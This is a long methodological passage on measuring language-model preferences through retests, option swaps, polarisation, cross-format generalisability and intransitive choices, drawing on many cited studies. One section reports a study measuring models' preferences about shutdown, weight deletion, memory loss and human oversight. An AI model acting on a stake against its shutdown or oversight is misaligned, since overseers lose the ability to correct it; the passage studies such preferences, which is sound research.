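A high P, measured at temperature 1 with many answers in both orders, rules out random choice and a fixed preference for one slot. It doesn't show that the choices are consistent with each other. A model with a fixed but arbitrary winner for every pair could have a P of 1 and still have cycles in a quarter of all triplets. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that more decisive preferences might still be "merely random arrangements", but their largest models had cycle rates below 1%, which makes this implausible for those models.

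A model's choices on new pairs can be predicted from its other choices, which is further evidence that it does not pick winners arbitrarily. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted one utility score per option for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four domains: religions, animals, countries and policies. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

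Strong, orderly choices did not make the models work harder, though. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried to use preferred outcomes to improve task performance and found no reliable effect. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, describes a similar test. Models worked on essays, grant projects, incidents and Chinese passages, and a panel of three language models compared the results. No model did reliably better work for the outcomes it had preferred in paired choices. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that consistent preferences predicted the advice models gave, but did not reliably predict how well they performed tasks.

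Whether high polarisation indicates a "real" preference therefore depends on how "preference" is defined. Wang and colleagues define it as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and by that definition strong choices in both orders are direct evidence. Someone who thinks a preference must also motivate effort needs a different experiment, because P doesn't measure effort.

### A stable even split

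Low polarisation makes single answers unpredictable, but the choice probability can still be stable. If a model picks the story task in 48 of 100 trials today and 53 of 100 next week, the two results are close, even though two individual answers match only about half the time. In Puech and colleagues' data, the 16 answers were not unanimous for about 60% of pairs. Yet when they split the four answers to each prompt in half, the reliability of the resulting scores was 0.99.

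Uncertain choices can also reflect the options themselves. Two of the benchmark's authors judged 204 of the same comparisons without seeing the model's choices. They agreed on 55% of the comparisons where the model gave its favourite a probability below 0.7, and on 82% of those where it gave the maximum of 0.9. The sample is small, and one of the two had written the student profiles.

An even split can have several causes. P is 0 both for a model that chooses at random and for one that always picks the first slot, so a study should report p1 and p2 alongside P. Even a 50:50 split within each order can have more than one explanation. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a theoretical study of how to learn a person's priorities, distinguishes a choice that is too trivial to matter from one in which weighty considerations conflict. A forced choice doesn't record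 that difference, or whether an answer was reluctant or decisive.

Offering a neutral answer recovers some of this information. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends", the share of stated answers that were neutral ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. In the tests of revealed preferences, Llama models mostly still picked a side, Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, and versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral in nearly all cases. The paper's later analysis excluded neutral answers because it needed complete rankings. For a study of preference strength, these answers are part of the result, although some may reflect a trained habit of answering "it depends" to questions about values.

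Showing that a model is indifferent takes more data than detecting a strong preference. Ten answers that split 5–5 are compatible with a true preference of 60:40, and a model with that preference would give its favourite a majority in only 63% of ten-answer samples. To establish that P is below about 0.1, a researcher needs a margin of ±0.05 around m, which takes roughly 385 answers. If that many answers split almost evenly in both orders, and the model picks a slightly improved story task over the energy task, the best explanation is that it is indifferent between the original two.

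## How the three measures are linked, and how to use them together

Retest disagreement (D), the flip rate (F) and polarisation (P) all depend on the same two probabilities, p1 and p2. For any one pair of options, two of the three measures therefore determine the third. The equations that connect them follow algebraically from the definitions, not from a published study. They assume that every call is independent and that p1 and p2 stay the same from call to call.

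### Flips are repeat noise plus an order effect

Let D be the average of the retest disagreement in the two orders:

D = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) = p1 + p2 − p1² − p2².

Multiplying out the flip rate gives

F = p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2 = p1 + p2 − 2·p1·p2.

Subtracting D from F leaves

F − D = p1² − 2·p1·p2 + p2² = (p1 − p2)².

The flip rate F is therefore the repeat noise D plus the square of the position bias, b = p1 − p2. In the running example, b is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D is 0.33, so F is 0.33 + 0.09 = 0.42.

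A square can't be negative, so F can't be smaller than D. Squaring also shrinks small effects. Changing a choice probability by 0.1 through order adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, while changing it by 0.3 adds nine. There can therefore be a moderate order effect even when the flip rate is close to the repeat noise.

### Polarisation follows from the other two

Adding D and F gives

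D + F = 2(p1 + p2) − (p1 + p2)².

Since p1 + p2 = 2m, the right-hand side is 4m − 4m², which equals 1 − (2m − 1)². So

D + F = 1 − P².

Mixing equal numbers of answers from both orders and drawing two at random gives the same result. Half the time, the two answers come from the same order and disagree with probability D. Otherwise, they come from different orders and disagree with probability F. Overall, they disagree with probability (D + F)/2, which equals 2m(1 − m), or 0.375 in the running example.

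A researcher who knows D and F for a pair can therefore calculate

P = √(1 − D − F) and |b| = √(F − D).

These formulas don't show which option the model prefers or which slot it favours, because reversing either one leaves D and F unchanged.

Polarisation within a single order adds no information to a retest, so a study that reports both high retest agreement and high within-order polarisation is reporting the same result twice. For one order, (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), and averaging this over both orders gives 1 − 2D. In the running example, the within-order polarisations are 0.8 and 0.2, and the mean of their squares is 0.34, which equals 1 − 2 × 0.33.

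### Averages over many pairs

Both equations also hold for averages over a set of pairs, as long as the researcher averages the squares:

mean F − mean D = mean of b², and mean D + mean F = 1 − mean of P².

Squaring the mean of P instead can give the wrong answer. The earlier comparison of P with K used two models, one that splits 75:25 on every pair and one that is certain on half the pairs and even on the rest. Both have a mean P of 0.5, but the mean of P² is 0.25 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, so D + F is 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If a study reports only a mean P of 0.5, D + F could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75.

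The equation for b² also gives an upper limit on repeat noise in a study that swapped the options but never repeated a prompt. In Yazan's comparison of personal qualities, Claude Sonnet 5 flipped in 46.2% of pairs and had a mean position bias of 0.45. The mean of b² must be at least the square of that bias, 0.20, so repeat noise was at most 26%. GPT-5.6 Terra flipped in 18.8% of pairs and had a bias of 0.07, so its limit is 18.3%. Repeat noise could therefore explain nearly all of Terra's flips, but at most slightly more than half of Claude Sonnet 5's.

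If a model's answers never vary, p1 and p2 are each 0 or 1, so D is zero and F = 1 − P². P is also 0 or 1 for each pair, so the mean polarisation is one minus the flip rate. At temperature 0, apart from rounding differences, the flip rate therefore determines the other two measures.

### Four responders that single measures confuse

Four imaginary responders show why one measure is not enough.

| Responder | p1 | p2 | D | F | P | b |
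|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slot-follower | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The slot-follower scores higher than the firm responder on a retest, although its answers don't depend on what the options are. The coin-flipper and the mixed responder both flip half the time, even though the mixed responder picks x in 70% of its answers and the coin-flipper in 50%. Polarisation is 0 for both the coin-flipper and the slot-follower, and position bias is 0 for both the firm responder and the coin-flipper.

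You can tell all four apart using any two of D, F and P. D and F are usually the easiest to collect, because each requires only comparing two answers.

### How large repeat noise is in practice

Several recent studies measured repeats and reorderings together, though none tested a model's own preferences. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) used knowledge questions from MMLU. Denney and DiGiuseppe had JEV, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, compare people's answers to survey questions. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested JEV and eleven other models for social stereotypes. The equations apply to any choice between two options, but noise on a knowledge question doesn't predict noise in a choice between two tasks.

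| Study | Model | Repeats that disagree | Reorderings that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ok and colleagues | gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Ok and colleagues | gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Ok and colleagues | gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| Denney and DiGiuseppe | JEV | 1.4% | 8.8% and 8.5% |
| Mozo Quesada and colleagues | Nimble-9B | up to 0.8% | 13–25% |
| Mozo Quesada and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | up to 1.6% | 14–28% |
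| Mozo Quesada and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | up to 4.2% | 38–73% |

Ok and colleagues' results show that a flip rate can be misleading without a retest. They presented each question in four rotated orders, and gpt-6-luna changed its answer at least once on 34.2% of the questions. That rate counts any change across four calls, whereas two calls disagreed on 21.0% of questions when the orders differed and on 16.8% when the order was the same. For the other two models, reordering changed answers about as often as repeating did. Ok and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from these measurements how much of the flip rate comes from the order.

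They repeated only the original order, which can distort the comparison for a single pair. If a researcher repeats only the prompt with x first, the gap between flips and repeat noise is

F − 2p1(1 − p1) = (p1 − p2)(2p1 − 1),

which can be negative. In the running example, repeats disagree 18% of the time when the story task comes first and 48% of the time when it comes second, while the flip rate is 42%. Repeating only the first order makes the order look very important, and repeating only the second makes it look irrelevant. The error cancels over many pairs if chance decides which option comes first in the repeated order. Repeating both orders avoids the problem altogether.

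Order caused most of JEV's flips in Denney and DiGiuseppe's study. When they sent 493 requests again, 98.6% had the same winner, which puts repeat disagreement between about 0.7% and 2.9%. JEV flipped in 8.8% of pairs when it compared explanations of interest rates and in 8.5% when it compared predictions about a US debt crisis. A constant preference for one position doesn't explain these flips, because JEV leaned toward the second statement by 3.6 percentage points in the first set and barely leaned either way in the second. Order also had little effect on the final ranking, since the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

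### What the audit of decision models adds

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* uses a protocol that runs each item in two orders if the order could matter, repeats ten of the thirteen model configurations, and reads the probabilities a model assigns as well as the option it picks. In BBQ, one of the benchmarks, each question about social groups has three answers, one of which is a version of "can't tell". The swap exchanged the first two answers. In the repeats, the researchers shuffled the items, so the computer processed different ones together. In a separate run, they changed the number of items per batch.

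Shuffling changed 0.52% of the matched decisions on BBQ, and so did changing the batch size. Swapping positions changed between 0% and 72.6%, depending on the model and the category. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the order rather than from variation between runs. This is right for the models they ran repeatedly, under the settings they used. But nearly all of the local models ran at temperature 0, so their repeats measure rounding effects and would probably miss most of the noise at temperature 1.

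They found that Qwen3.5-9B flipped on 40–67% of items when it reasoned before answering and on 18–27% when it didn't. They attribute the difference to the reasoning process, but that conclusion needs repeat runs of the reasoning version, which they left out to save computing time. The reasoning version typically wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer, so a rounding difference early in the text could lead to a different choice. The flip rate would then count ordinary variation between runs as an effect of order.

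JEV flipped on at most 2.1% of items in any BBQ category, a far lower rate than in Denney and DiGiuseppe's comparisons. When the question didn't contain enough information, it chose the "can't tell" answer 99.5% of the time, so it made few other choices that could flip. A low flip rate can therefore simply mean that the model nearly always picks a neutral option.

The study's second benchmark showed models two sentences and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. Some models chose the same slot almost every time, whichever sentence was in it. The table gives the average probability that a model identified the stereotypical sentence.

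| Model | Stereotypical sentence first | Stereotypical sentence second | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.816 |

Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to almost every question, and Qwen3.5-0.8B answered "no". Neither model was judging the sentences, even though their means look neutral. Here, a bias towards "yes" or "no" has the same effect as a bias towards one position.

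Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe gpt-oss-20B as nearly position-invariant because its two averages differ by only 0.019. But this difference is a mean of b, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out, and the same two averages are compatible with a flip rate anywhere from 2% to 37%. The true rate is probably toward the lower end, since gpt-oss-20B flipped on only 2.5–6.4% of BBQ items.

### Repeating only the hard pairs

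Repeats cost money, and most of them go to pairs whose winner is already clear. *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) tested a cheaper procedure with three unnamed language models. The models judged which of two documents better suited a search query, or which of two responses was better. They judged each pair 12 times in each order at temperature 0.1.

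For all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset, the model gave the same answer all 12 times in at least one order. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that in the stable order the preferred option is in the favoured slot, so the model's preferences for the option and the slot reinforce each other. In the other order these preferences conflict, and the answers can vary. The mixed responder in the table above has a weaker version of this pattern.

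The low temperature makes such stability easy to obtain. A model that picks an option 60% of the time at temperature 1 would pick it about 98% of the time at temperature 0.1, and 12 such answers would all agree 81% of the time. The finding may therefore not hold at the temperature people normally use.

The procedure works as follows:

1. Ask once in each order.
2. If both answers name the same option, record it as the winner and stop.
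3. If they differ, ask once more in each order and take the majority of all the answers so far.
4. Continue until one option leads or each order has had 12 calls.

This reduced the average from 24 calls per pair to between 3.1 and 9.4, with the same accuracy as the full set. In a second version, the model's stated confidence determined when to stop trying to resolve a tie, which saved more calls but slightly lowered accuracy.

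The procedure finds winners efficiently but is a poor way to measure stability. In the running example, it stops after the first round 58% of the time, which leaves one answer per order and no estimate of D. Keeping only those early winners also overstates the preference, just as discarding flipped pairs does. A researcher can still estimate F from the first round, because every pair completes it. To estimate D, the researcher needs to repeat a random sample of pairs a fixed number of times.

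The study also includes a case where opposite flips nearly cancel in the average position bias. In one dataset, a model favoured the first slot in 30% of pairs and the second slot in 33%, and was fully consistent in only 37%.

### A design that measures all three

A preference study can collect everything it needs with four calls per pair:

1. Draw the pairs at random from the full set of options. If a fitting procedure chose additional pairs because they were close, leave them out of the stability figures.
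2. Use the temperature and the way of answering, with or without reasoning, that the conclusions are about.
3. Send each pair twice in each order, in fresh sessions with response caching off.
4. Mix both orders and all repeats in one random sequence.
5. Convert every letter to the option it stands for, and count refusals and unusable replies separately.

Steps 3 and 4 keep D and F comparable. Suppose a model answers at random, with no preference and no order effect. If its repeats all come from a cache, D falls to 0, but F stays at 0.5 because the swapped prompt is a new request. The equations would then wrongly give 0.71 for both P and |b|. Running all prompts in one order on Monday and all swapped prompts on Friday carries a similar risk, because a model update in between would raise F but not D.

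With two answers per order, D is the share of the two same-order comparisons that disagree, and F is the share of the four cross-order comparisons that disagree. Suppose the model picks the story task both times when it comes first, but picks the story task and the energy task once each when the story task comes second. One of the two same-order comparisons and two of the four cross-order comparisons disagree, so D and F are both estimated at 0.5. These estimates are unreliable for a single pair, but their averages over many pairs are correct.

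These averages also correct an upward bias in the usual estimate of polarisation, P. For a model that picks at random, the true value is zero, but the usual estimate from four answers averages 0.38. Estimating P² as 1 − D − F gives an average of zero, although the result can be negative for a single pair of tasks. The correction still matters with ten answers per order. If the model picks the story task nine times in one order and six times in the other, the usual estimates are 0.5 for P and 0.30 for b. Calculating D from pairs of answers gives 0.37, which lowers the estimates to 0.46 and 0.23.

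Equal numbers of calls per order are simplest but not essential. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to a user's opinions, used 21 calls in one order and 12 in the other, and all 33 answers were the same in 82.7% of the combinations of question and model. When the numbers are unequal, a researcher has to calculate p1 and p2 separately before averaging them, because pooling the 33 answers would give a slot-follower a polarisation of 0.27 instead of 0.

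If the provider exposes token probabilities, one call per order gives p1 and p2, which are enough to calculate D, F and P. A few repeated calls are still useful for measuring noise that the token probabilities from a single call miss.

### The four numbers to report

A study should report D, F, polarisation and the signed position bias b, and specify whether the polarisation figure is the mean of P or the square root of the mean of P². The sign of b can't be determined from D, F and P. A b near zero means different things depending on the gap between F and D.

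| F − D | b | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Order has little effect, and D shows how noisy the choices are |
| Large | Far from 0 | The model mostly favours one slot |
| Large | Near 0 | Order matters, but the favoured slot varies from pair to pair |

Ok and colleagues extend the relation between b and F to questions with more than two options. If every option appears equally often in each position, a common measure of how unevenly answers fall across the letters equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the flipped answers.

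The two factors respond to different remedies. Across 41 open models, Ok and colleagues found that correcting for a model's bias toward particular letters made the flips less one-sided but hardly less common. Combining each order with its reverse mainly reduced the number of flips. In about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping, the stable answer was wrong, so a lower flip rate is not always an improvement.

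A report should define each measure next to its numbers, because papers use the same terms differently. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the "flip rate" of 14% is retest disagreement, the share of verdicts that change when the same comparison is repeated. In *Language Model Council*, "position bias" is the share of inconsistent answers after a swap, and "polarization" is the gap between the highest and lowest scores a judge gives. The report should also state the temperature, the number of calls per order, the method for choosing pairs, and the share of refusals.

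### Intervals, and why shared options widen them

For a flip rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it works for rates near zero. With an observed rate f on n independent pairs and z = 1.96, it runs over

( f + z²/2n ± z·√( f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

A flip rate of 10% on 200 independent pairs has a 95% interval of about 6.6% to 14.9%. If none of the 200 pairs flips, the interval still reaches 1.9%.

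Extra calls on the same pair don't count as extra pairs. Four cross-order comparisons on each of 200 pairs make 800 comparisons, and treating them as independent would narrow the interval to 8.1–12.3%. But if a model always gives the same answer when the same prompt is repeated, all four comparisons on a pair give the same result, and the correct interval is the one for 200 pairs.

The difference between F and D is harder to estimate than either rate. With 200 pairs, one swap and one repeat per pair, and rates of 10% and 7%, the three-point difference has a margin of error of up to about six points. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), a study of models that sort items into ordered categories, uses a McNemar test for this comparison. The test counts only the items where either the swap or the repeat changes the answer, but not both. Suppose the swap alone changes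 the answer on 30 items and the repeat alone changes it on 12. If order had no effect, a split at least this uneven toward the swap would occur about 0.4% of the time.

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but in most preference studies they share options. Twenty-one tasks make 210 pairs, and each task appears in 20 of them. If one task has an ambiguous description, many of its 20 comparisons may flip together. Let ρ be the correlation between the flips of two pairs that share an option. For K options with every pair tested, the variance of the average flip rate grows by a factor of

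1 + 2(K − 2)ρ.

With 21 tasks and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.9, so the 210 pairs give about as much information as 72 independent ones. The interval around a 10% flip rate widens from 6.6–14.8% to about 5–19%. In Yazan's study, each quality appeared in 31 of the 496 pairs. The same correlation there would double the standard error, from about two percentage points if the pairs were independent to about four, but the gap between flip rates of about 20% and 44% would still be clear.

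If the pool is large enough, a researcher can avoid the problem by using each option only once. Two hundred independent pairs then need 400 options, far fewer than the 6,000 tasks in Gilg and colleagues' pool. With a small pool, the researcher can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data, and should resample options rather than pairs. Each round draws options at random with replacement, keeps the pairs whose options were both drawn, gives more weight to pairs whose options were drawn more than once, and recalculates D, F, P and b. The spread over a thousand or so rounds gives intervals that allow for one unusual task affecting all of its comparisons.

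## What stable answers leave untested

A model can do well on retests and swaps and still choose differently when a researcher asks another kind of question or sets the choice inside a different task. Suppose a model picks the story task 95% of the time when asked plainly, but picks the energy task 95% of the time when the same choice comes up while it is writing a video script. If the order of the options makes no difference in either setting, D and F are 0.095 and P is 0.9 in both, the same as for the firm responder, even though the model's favourite has changed.

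The equation that links flips to repeat noise also covers this case, because it holds for any two prompts that offer the same options. If the model picks x with probability p in one setting and q in the other, and D is the average retest disagreement, answers from the two settings disagree with probability

D + (p − q)².

Here that is 0.095 + 0.81 = 0.905. The swap measures this gap for order alone. Other changes need their own tests.

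### Five ways to ask about the same outcome

Published measurements of what models prefer disagree. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences, but Mikaelson and colleagues later found them in only 10.4% of their combinations of model and category. The two studies used different models, outcomes and prompts, so any of these could explain the difference. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, from August 2026, the independent researcher Jason Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the question format.

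He used 15 outcomes that matter for AI welfare, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, human oversight and repetitive work. He tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on every outcome in five formats, with five repeats of each.

| Format | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pick one of two described situations | Thurstonian utility |
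| Self-prediction | Predict which of two situations it is about to pick | Thurstonian utility |
| Points game, levels in numbers | Collect points, one option for which also brings the outcome at a stated level | Level at which it gives up the points |
| Points game, levels in words | The same, with the levels described in words | Level at which it gives up the points |
| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate |

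Similar formats produced similar rankings of the outcomes. Averaged over the models, the rankings from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points games at 0.86. But the forced-choice rankings correlated at only 0.01 with those from the numerical points game and at −0.29 with those from the verbal one. The negative correlation may be a mistake, since Hung had to write the favourable end of the verbal scale himself and a reversed scale would produce the same result. The 0.01 correlation doesn't depend on that wording.

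The points games' scales may not match across outcomes, which could lower these correlations. The games rank outcomes by the level at which the model stops, but shutdown and repetitive work at the same level may not be equally bad. A forced choice avoids this problem by comparing the two outcomes directly.

### How generalisability theory divides the variation

Hung used generalisability theory, a statistical method that Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to find out how much of a score is due to the model. The method treats a score as one draw from all the measurements a researcher could have made, and estimates how much of the variation between measurements comes from each thing that changed.

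Suppose we score two models from 0 to 100 on how much they favour the story task, and each model's score is the same on every repeat. Here are two possible results.

| | Format 1 | Format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, model 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Case A, model 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Case B, model 1 | 80 | 70 |
| Case B, model 2 | 40 | 50 |

In case A, every retest is perfect, yet which model likes the story task more depends on the format. The combination of model and format accounts for all the variance that separates the models. In case B, model 1 leads in both formats. The models average 75 and 45, which gives a variance of 450. The combination of model and format has an estimated variance of 100, which is halved to 50 by averaging over two formats. Subtracting that 50 from 450 leaves 400 for the models themselves. The combination therefore accounts for 100 out of 500 (400 + 100), or 20%, of the variance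 that separates them.

Hung's study has 15 outcomes instead of one task, so a model's pattern of scores across the outcomes should carry over between formats. He put the scores from each model and format on a common scale, then divided the variance as follows.

| Source of variation in the scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Ranking that all models share in every format | 17.9% |
| Ranking that all models share in one format only | 29.7% |
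| Pattern specific to a model, the same in every format | 2.7% |
| Pattern specific to a model and a format | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 31.1% |

All the variation between models is in the third and fourth rows, with 87.6% of it in the fourth. Hung compared this figure with 200 simulated studies in which each model had the same preferences in all five formats. In those simulations, sampling noise alone put an average of 28% of the variation in the fourth row, and never more than 44%.

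The generalisability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in a model's measured pattern that new formats and repeats would reproduce. With n(f) formats and n(r) repeats,

G = V(model) / ( V(model) + V(format)/n(f) + V(repeat)/(n(f) · n(r)) ).

The three variances are 0.028 for the pattern that holds in every format, 0.196 for the pattern specific to a format, and 0.328 for repeats. G is 0.348 with five formats and five repeats, and 0.051 with one format asked once. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises G only to 0.378, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

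More repeats reduce only the last term of the formula. With a single format and unlimited repeats, G approaches 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196), or about 0.12. A model can therefore show high test-retest agreement within one format even when different formats barely agree on how it differs from other models.

### What the 87.6% applies to

This result is about differences between models. If every model had the same ranking of outcomes in every format, V(model) and G would both be zero, even though each model's preferences would carry over perfectly across formats. Someone who wants to know what one model prefers, rather than how it differs from others, should count the ranking all models share as part of the preference. Adding the shared rows to the formula raises G from 0.35 to about 0.65 for Hung's design and lowers the number of formats needed for 0.80 from 38 to about 11, but a single format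 with five repeats still gives only 0.27.

The coefficient also varied widely when Hung analysed each outcome separately. It was 0.89 for human oversight, so differences between the models' attitudes to oversight mostly persisted across formats. It was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing interaction. Hung therefore found no lasting difference between models on these outcomes across the five formats, though the models may still have preferences about them. The result matters in practice because Anthropic has promised to question its models before retiring them and to publish their answers. Hung argues that such answers will depend on the questions as well as the model.

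Hung wrote the paper alone during a research sprint, and the analysis is less complete than the design. The method needs a score in every cell, so he dropped Claude, Llama and Hermes, a version of Llama with different post-training, which left five models. Claude refused 18.4% of requests, and all its usable answers to the exchange-rate questions were zero. Gemini answered 96% of those questions with zero but stayed in the analysis. Putting such nearly constant scores on a common scale magnifies the few that differ, which could exaggerate the effect of format. However, the share stayed between 78% and 93% when he left out any one format, any one model, or the four outcomes that fitted the verbal scale worst.

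The estimate of 38 formats is less certain because it depends on future formats resembling a random sample of the five he tested, two of which gave almost identical results. He also used only one wording and one setting per format, so the study can't measure how much wording or setting affects the results.

### Free text, fixed replies and reversed scales

The format of the reply can change the scores even when the question stays the same. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among twelve tasks, from writing a short poem to producing a guide for making a deadly opioid. They answered either in free text or in a structured reply that had to name one option. Bradley-Terry scores, with doing nothing set to zero, had the same sign in both formats, so each model preferred the same tasks to doing nothing either way. The size of the scores differed, for some tasks by more than the sampling error.

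This is partly because both models often declined to choose between two tasks they disliked when replying in free text, which left little information about the bottom of the ranking. The structured reply forced them to choose. All the scores also depend on how attractive the model finds "do nothing". If that option becomes more attractive in one reply format, every other task scores lower.

When the models chose between sequences of two tasks, a sequence's score also wasn't exactly the sum of its tasks' scores, which retesting single tasks can't reveal. Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If the scores simply added, two tasks that each beat doing nothing should also beat it together.

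Khan and colleagues found that small changes of format often shifted models' opinion ratings by more than average human answers vary between countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with four-point answer scales. They varied the format by reversing the direction of the scale and by having the models answer with either a number or the full text of an answer. They compared the resulting shifts with the spread of average human answers across 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on the four-point scale.

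The models ran at temperature 0, so an ordinary retest would have shown very little variation. Reversing the scale resembles a position swap and would affect an equivalent of the flip rate, but replacing numbers with words would not. The models are old now, and ratings on a scale may be more fragile than choices between two options. Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model that resembles a culture on some issues resembles it on others. When they grouped models and countries by only a few cultural dimensions, the groups were close to random, so a stable answer on one topic was a poor guide to answers on other topics.

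### The same choice inside a news article or a video script

People rarely ask a model to choose between two options with no surrounding task. Trhlik and colleagues set such choices in four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. They added a line before the question to describe the task and a line after the options instructing the model to reason within it. They compared the results with those from a neutral prompt that contained only the question. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

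In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual (democracy and life expectancy). Each model saw every pair 20 times in each order and in each setting. To test whether the setting affected choices, the researchers kept only the decisions in which the model chose the same country in both orders, about 80% of the total, and left out those that flipped with the order.

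For each model and trait, they compared every pair of settings, 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 111 (37%), where chance would produce about 15. Significant differences were most common for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33 of 60 comparisons) and least common for Llama 3.1 8B (15 of 60). With so many answers, even a small shift can be significant, so these counts show how common the differences were, not how large. The rankings give a better idea of size. The average gap between richer and poorer countries moved by 1.9 places out of 15 between settings on matters of taste, and by 0.4 on factual traits.

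Compared with its own average across settings, each model favoured richer countries more under the neutral prompt and poorer countries more when it wrote a video script. A study that uses only the neutral prompt therefore measures one end of the range rather than a typical result.

In a second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, and the researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities for each setting. The broad order of the categories stayed mostly the same, but rankings within categories changed. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn Mazeika and colleagues' rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life into either about four American lives or about 25.

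On the logarithmic curve used to calculate that rate, with a = 0.5 as before, a change of 0.45 in one utility can multiply the rate by about 2.47. The same change can leave most of the ranking intact, so a stable ranking doesn't justify a precise statement about how many lives a model would trade.

Trhlik and colleagues report that changing the setting had a much larger effect than rewording the prompt or changing the temperature. It is hard to tell whose preference the answer expresses. In a video script, the model has to write in the first person for the presenter, so it may choose the answer that suits the script. This explains a changed answer about which country has cooler people better than a changed answer about which has the higher life expectancy.

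### Choices that don't fit together

D, F and P each measure one pair at a time, so they can't detect a conflict between pairs. If a model always picks x over y, y over z and z over x, D and F are zero and P is 1 for every pair. A model with a consistent ranking can also produce such cycles if its choices are noisy. This complicated Wang and colleagues' count of cycles.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether that kind of noise is enough to explain the inconsistencies. They had seven openly available models compare every pair within each of four 50-item lists: jokes, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and pedestrians from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. They presented each pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, using random letters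 as labels.

The test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, x must beat z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. For example, if the story task beats the energy task 70% of the time and the energy task beats a third task 60% of the time, the story task should beat the third at least 70% of the time. If it wins only 55% of the time, it falls short by 15 percentage points.

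A small sample can produce a shortfall by chance, so Chawla and colleagues calculated how large it should be if one ranking lay behind all the choices:

1. They gave each item a score equal to its average share of wins against all the others.
2. They fitted a curve that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. It could have any shape, provided it never fell and passed through 50% at a difference of zero.
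3. From these probabilities, they simulated 1,000 data sets with as many answers per pair as the real one.
4. They compared the average shortfall in the real choices with the shortfalls in the simulated ones.

The real shortfall was larger in nearly every combination of model and list. To rule out effects of wording and order, the researchers repeated the test separately for each prompt in each order, and the excess remained. The excess ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. In one example, gpt-oss-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

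The test rules out a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item, but not one whose noise varies between items. Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model lets some options be noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.05, 0.05 and 2. The model then predicts that x beats y 94% of the time, y beats z 64% of the time, and x beats z 76% of the time. That breaks the rule by 18 percentage points, even though the options have a single ranking of x, y, z. Unequal noise can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

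Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it ranks x above y above z in a third of its answers, y above z above x in another third, and z above x above y in the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but across all the answers x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two thirds of the time. Condorcet described the same effect in elections in 1785.

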